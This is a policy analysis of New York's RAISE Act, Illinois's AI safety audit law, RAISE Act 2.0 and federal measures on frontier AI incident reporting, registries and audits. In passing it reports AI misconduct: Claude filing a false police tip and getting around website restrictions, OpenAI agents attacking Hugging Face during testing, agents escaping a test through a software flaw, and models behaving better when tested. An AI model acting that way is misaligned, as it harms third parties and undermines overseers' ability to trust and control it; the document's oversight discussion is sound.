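Even if Haiku 4.5 is a frontier model, the tip falls outside the definition. Nobody took model weights, and there is no sign of death, injury or enormous damage. The false tip could have deceived only the police, and the definition covers only deception of the developer. Any website restriction that Claude got around was not one of Anthropic's controls, and getting around Anthropic's own restrictions would count only if Claude had also deceived Anthropic.

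Anthropic would almost certainly not have to file a report about these actions. Some of them happened during ordinary internal use, so the exception for evaluations would not cover them all, but an unwanted form on a police website does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

The false tip took about two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called unacceptable. New York's 72-hour limit would not have helped even if the event had qualified, because the 72 hours do not start until the company notices the event.

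The legislature had some reason to keep the definition narrow, because AI agents constantly make small mistakes and a duty to report all of them within 72 hours would overwhelm the office with trivial reports. But a definition that excludes the Hugging Face attack will also exclude many of the warnings that might come before a disaster. DIGIT may be able to cover some of these by rule, for example by asking large developers for a quarterly list of cases in which a model got past a control and affected someone else's computers.

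### An annual report about a handful of companies

DIGIT will find it hard to keep incidents anonymous in its yearly report, due from 2028, because so few companies will be filing. If the first report describes a cyberattack by an unreleased model during internal testing, and one company has already written publicly about such an attack, readers will guess which company it was. Rivals can guess more easily because each can rule itself out. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, which makes guessing slightly harder because an incident may have come from a company that is not on the list. To hide the company's identity, DIGIT would have to remove the details that might help other developers prevent a similar attack.

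CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a former pilot, uses aviation as a model to argue that confidential reporting of AI incidents needs public learning alongside it. The American aviation system receives tens of thousands of confidential reports a year from pilots, controllers and other staff, so it can publish a detailed account of a near miss without revealing who was involved. That would be hard to do in a system that receives only two reports a year.

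Outsiders will not learn much about trends from the totals either. Suppose critical safety incidents happen independently at a steady average of two a year. Any given year would have about a 14% chance of no incidents and about a 14% chance of four or more. In more than a quarter of years, then, the total would be either zero or at least twice the average, even though nothing about safety had changed. A zero would be particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models behaved well, that what they did fell outside the definition, or that a developer failed to notice or report an incident.

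Comparing New York's incident total with California's should be more informative. California's yearly reports start in 2027, and the two states define incidents in nearly the same way, so most incidents reported to one should also be reported to the other. If California counted four for 2027 and New York counted one, the difference would need an explanation. It might be innocent, since New York's act applies only to models with some connection to the state and the two reports may cover different periods. A developer might also have reported incidents to one state and not the other.

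The act also lets DIGIT include in the report any other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, and requires it to anonymize and combine only the information about incidents. DIGIT could report, for example, how many listed companies had frameworks covering all ten subjects, how often companies redacted their frameworks, and whether it had asked any company to correct its disclosure statement. Outsiders could check the first two figures against the companies' websites and get some idea of how carefully DIGIT reads the frameworks.

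## 2026: the dispute over audits, secrecy and federal control

Outsiders still depend mostly on documents that AI developers write about themselves. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require independent audits of the largest developers, and two New York legislators proposed state-licensed examiners. Another proposal would keep the most sensitive reports secret but share them with officials in more states. Critics object that laws like New York's give officials too much power, or that only the federal government should regulate AI.

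### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The act uses the same compute and revenue tests as New York's law and sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*).

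Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire one.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

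The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full text of any document the developer has redacted for the public. But the developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and may stop them from taking notes or making copies.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries and honest public statements. The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, assess the company's internal controls and explain what kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If a developer skips the audit, the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties as large as those in New York's act.

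Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. An audit could have settled much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have read the internal test results and the records of which safeguards were running. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's published framework and system card. The auditor would also have had to state in writing whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

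Audits should also help when a company on New York's list releases a model without a transparency report and outsiders can't tell whether the model needed one. To check compliance, an auditor has to know which models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company's training records would show that.

### What the auditors could miss

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They may be right, but Illinois's version has large gaps.

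The biggest problem is that the auditor compares a company with its own framework, and the act sets no minimum standard for what a framework must achieve. A company that promises one cheap test and runs it has complied. New York has the same problem. In her memorandum on the original RAISE Act, Governor Hochul promised frameworks with "standardized criteria", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final act only lists subjects that each framework must cover.

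Senator Andrew Gounardes tried to fix this in May 2026 with a bill that would have an office in New York's Department of Financial Services set minimum standards for frameworks, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026). Another of his bills, published by the New York State Senate, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a developer complies with its framework. Each bill would be less effective without the other, because a verifier can do little with an undemanding framework, and officials would struggle to enforce a demanding one without someone inside the company to check compliance.

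The Illinois audit also does not cover incident reports. It covers only the section of the act on frameworks and related documents, and the duty to report incidents and the registration form both fall outside that section. An auditor who found an unreported incident would have to mention it only if it also showed a material breach of the rules under audit.

A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If OpenAI had finished an annual audit that March, the next auditor might not have examined the test until the following year. Auditors who hope to be hired again also have a commercial reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed.

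State officials may not see much more of the audit than the public does. The developer sends them a redacted copy, and the act still allows redactions if they ask for access to the report. The act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, although its drafters evidently expected them to obtain some, since another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests.

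### A second filer list

Illinois will also publish a list of filers. From 1 January 2027, the same day as in New York, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement covers the same types of information as New York's (names, addresses, owners and contacts), and the fine for not filing is also $1,000 a day. Illinois requires renewal every year, rather than every two years as in New York, so its information should be somewhat more current.

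Outsiders will therefore be able to compare the two states' lists, as privacy groups did with data brokers. Differences should be easier to interpret here, because both states use the same thresholds and cover models developed, deployed or operated at least partly within their borders. A company that files only in Illinois has in effect conceded that it is a large frontier developer. It could still claim that it doesn't develop, deploy or operate models in New York, but that would be hard to believe if it had paying customers in Chicago.

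The second registry may also give reporters another way to find out who owns a private developer. Illinois exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and unredacted audits from its public-records law, but does not list disclosure statements among the exemptions. If DIGIT withholds the owners' names, a reporter could request them from Illinois, though the state's general exceptions might also cover the names.

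### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a more ambitious bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop, it would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion doing so over three years.

This would cover rich laboratories that sell little or nothing. Larkfield, the invented developer with revenue of $200 million, does not have to register under the current act. If it spent $400 million a year on frontier models, it would reach $1.2 billion in three years and fall under the new bill. Safe Superintelligence could also fall under the bill before it has sold a product.

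If spending were the only test, though, some companies now covered would no longer be. Oxbow, the invented developer owned by a supermarket chain, used 2.1 × 10^26 operations to train its model. Suppose it rented chips for $2 an hour and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training would take about 146 million chip-hours and cost about $292 million. Even if Oxbow paid its researchers well, its spending could be far below $1 billion, so legislators who want to cover both kinds of company would need both tests.

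Spending would be hard for outsiders to check, because private companies rarely publish their accounts. For a laboratory with no revenue, the total it has raised from investors and lenders gives a rough upper limit on its spending.

Covered developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of future ones. They would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. The current act requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company could write one without revealing how much of its research is automated. That matters because a company's systems could become much more capable between two annual audits if its models help build their successors.

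Automated research is hard to measure. One company might report the share of its code that AI writes, and another the share of experiments that run without a person choosing them. Both could report 80% even if people made most of the important decisions at one company and hardly any at the other. The reports would be useful mainly for tracking a single company over time, unless DIGIT told all companies what to count.

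The bill would also require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. While Illinois auditors mostly check whether a company did what it promised, these examiners could presumably also judge whether the promises were good enough, or whether the company was right to consider a risk low.

Ben Snyder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now learn about risks mostly from voluntary disclosures and employees, who sometimes sacrifice their careers by speaking up. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. He wants examiners who know enough to question companies "without companies being able to run circles around them".

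It may be hard to find enough examiners. Few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would examine, or might like to. Even a good examiner could miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, or fail to notice that a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use.

Two other provisions go well beyond disclosure. One would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The other would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. If the bill does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

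### Sharing reports that the public cannot read

Some information about AI risk is unsafe to publish. Suppose a developer tells DIGIT that its agents escaped a test by exploiting a flaw in widely used software. If DIGIT published the report, criminals could use the flaw before anyone fixed it. The developer would also have good reason to make its next report as vague as possible.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. Withholding the methods gave defenders a head start, and it did not require hiding the problem, since the companies told the public that the weaknesses existed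 and that newer standards were unaffected.

Narayan accepts that the reports should be confidential but wants more officials to see them. In September 2026, he proposed in Lawfare that states share frontier AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Most states have no law that would give their officials information about the risks of a developer's unreleased models. New York could start sharing without new legislation, because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator and is already allowed to send such reports to other government bodies.

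States without AI laws would learn the most from New York. Texas, for example, might learn of a dangerous incident at a data centre on its territory. California and Illinois would learn less, because the same large developers must send them similar reports directly.

The plan may be difficult to carry out, however, because developers in California and Illinois send their reports to emergency-management agencies, which do not supervise banks and may not have access to a financial regulators' platform. Illinois may also be unable to share its reports with other states. Its act lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois's own agencies.

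Sharing also weakens the security argument for keeping the reports secret. If ten people in each of fifty states could open a report, 500 people could leak it or lose a password. DIGIT could reduce this risk by sending most states a short warning and giving the technical details only to those that need them.

None of this would help outsiders check how well officials use the reports. The careless review of New York City's bias audits became known only because the state comptroller's staff reread the audits. If more states read the confidential reports, they could at least notice what DIGIT had missed.

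### Whether registration is a licence

A licence is permission a company must get before it acts. New York's registration requirement looks rather like one, because a developer that forgot to file would break the law even if it had excellent safeguards and its model had harmed no one.

But the act gives DIGIT no express power to reject a complete and truthful statement, and the developer does not have to pass a test. Similarly, it is illegal to drive an unregistered car, but the registration office does not check whether the owner can drive. China's approval system for generative AI services is much closer to a licence.

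The more serious worry is that registration could lead to wider executive power over AI. In *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation objected in particular to the attorney general's "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk", arguing that this would leave legislators and voters little say over safety standards. It was criticizing the 2025 text, which the legislature repealed and replaced in March 2026.

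Later events support the broader concern. Less than two months after Hochul signed the replacement, Gounardes introduced his bill on minimum standards, which would have officials prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". In September, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The RAISE Act 2.0 followed in October, with its power to limit computing. An office that can decide how much computing a developer may use has more control over that developer than many licensing authorities would.

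Supporters can reply that elected legislators would have to pass each of these bills. That reply is good for computing limits but weaker for the registration form, which DIGIT can lengthen by itself under the New York State Senate's text.

Fees raise a similar worry, because neither state's act caps what its office may spend. Illinois charges each large developer a share of the estimated cost for the current year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. If ten states each ran a $5 million office and divided the cost equally among the same five companies, each company would pay $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 2% for one with $500 million. The fees could therefore matter to the smallest companies covered, especially if other states copy the law.

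The sponsors present the fees as an advantage. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists an office "funded by fees on developers themselves" among the protections that New York has and California lacks. It also describes "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists.

Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, answered claims that such rules were impossible to follow or bad for business. (Alex Bores sponsored the act in the Assembly.) They noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had voluntarily joined the EU's Code of Practice. This is decent evidence that large companies can write safety frameworks, but weaker evidence that they would accept a regulator that can expand its own demands, since a company can leave a voluntary code.

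Developers might also object on free-speech grounds, as xAI did in its suit over California's training-data law. That argument would be weak against a registration form with names and addresses, but stronger against a rule that made companies publish their opinions about catastrophic risk.

### One national rule

Many opponents of state regulation would prefer a single federal rule. *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) accepts that New York's law resembles California's but argues that having two laws creates "more friction, not more coherence" and makes a national approach harder to reach. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that New York had avoided a patchwork by harmonizing its law with California's.

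Lawyers disagree in the same way about Illinois's law. Levi and colleagues write that it adds to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model taking shape across the three states.

So far, a company can apparently obey all three laws at once. Illinois, like New York, allows 72 hours to report most incidents, and a company that meets that deadline also meets California's longer one. A single safety framework can cover the same ten subjects in all three states. The extra forms, fees and audits cost money, but they don't require the company to build its models differently for each state. That would change if one state required a test that another had banned, or if several states set conflicting limits on computing.

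More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the core of the existing state laws, and that those laws are influencing ideas for a federal bill. Pritzker presented Illinois's law as a substitute for a federal law, saying at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

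On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Alston & Bird, its aim was to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order does not override any state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would need further action by a federal agency or a court, and that companies should assume the New York and California rules remain in force.

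A federal suit against New York could argue that the RAISE Act burdens interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have held that this also limits what states may do to that trade. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York has some protection from this argument because its act, unlike California's, covers only models with a connection to the state.

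New York would have a fairly strong defence. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farms in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. Registering would burden an AI company much less than building new barns burdens a farmer. Computing limits would be easier to challenge, because a New York limit could slow a training run in Texas.

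### The White House accord

The federal government has meanwhile adopted its own audits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House task force on AI has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters article, lists the six companies that agreed to this as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They will also form internal safety teams. SpaceX owns xAI, so the six include all five developers expected on New York's first list.

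Under the accord, auditors will start work at these companies a year before Illinois requires audits. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may begin without knowing what to require. Reports of the accord mention no duty to publish the audit findings and no penalty for a company that misses the deadline.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What the public can read | What stays confidential |
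|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Filer list, safety frameworks, transparency reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Registration from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Filer list, frameworks, transparency reports, redacted audits | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, unredacted audits |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
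| Narayan's sharing plan | Proposal | Nothing new | Reports shared between states |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | The companies' names and deadlines | Audit findings, unless someone chooses to release them |

The accord's audits might be more thorough than those in Illinois, because a company may speak more freely to an auditor whose report will stay private, but outsiders would be unable to tell. The state bans on misleading safety statements offer one safeguard, since a company that falsely announced a clean audit could face a penalty even though the audit was voluntary.

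The federal government has also gone further than New York in controlling releases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The objection that New York's form resembles a licence applies more strongly to this federal action.

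### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills could make such control permanent: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

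None of them would override stronger state laws. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "a federal floor, not a ceiling". Congress would set a minimum that states could exceed, so Illinois could keep its audits. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which probably improves the chances of a floor, though Trump could veto any bill.

Parekh also describes a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build better AI systems. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Officials could hardly enforce such a limit without the kind of information on automated research that the RAISE Act 2.0 would collect.

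Illinois officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules if its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are roughly equivalent. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it is voluntary. If Congress passed a suitable law, a developer could declare its intent to follow that law, and Illinois would treat the developer as complying with the state act as long as it followed the federal one.

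The Illinois General Assembly's text is unclear on whether a developer that follows the federal law instead would still have to register. The substitution applies to "this Act", which includes the registration section, so a company could argue that following the federal law was enough. If so, that would be another lawful reason for a company to be missing from Illinois's list, and outsiders would need to know which companies had chosen to follow the federal law.
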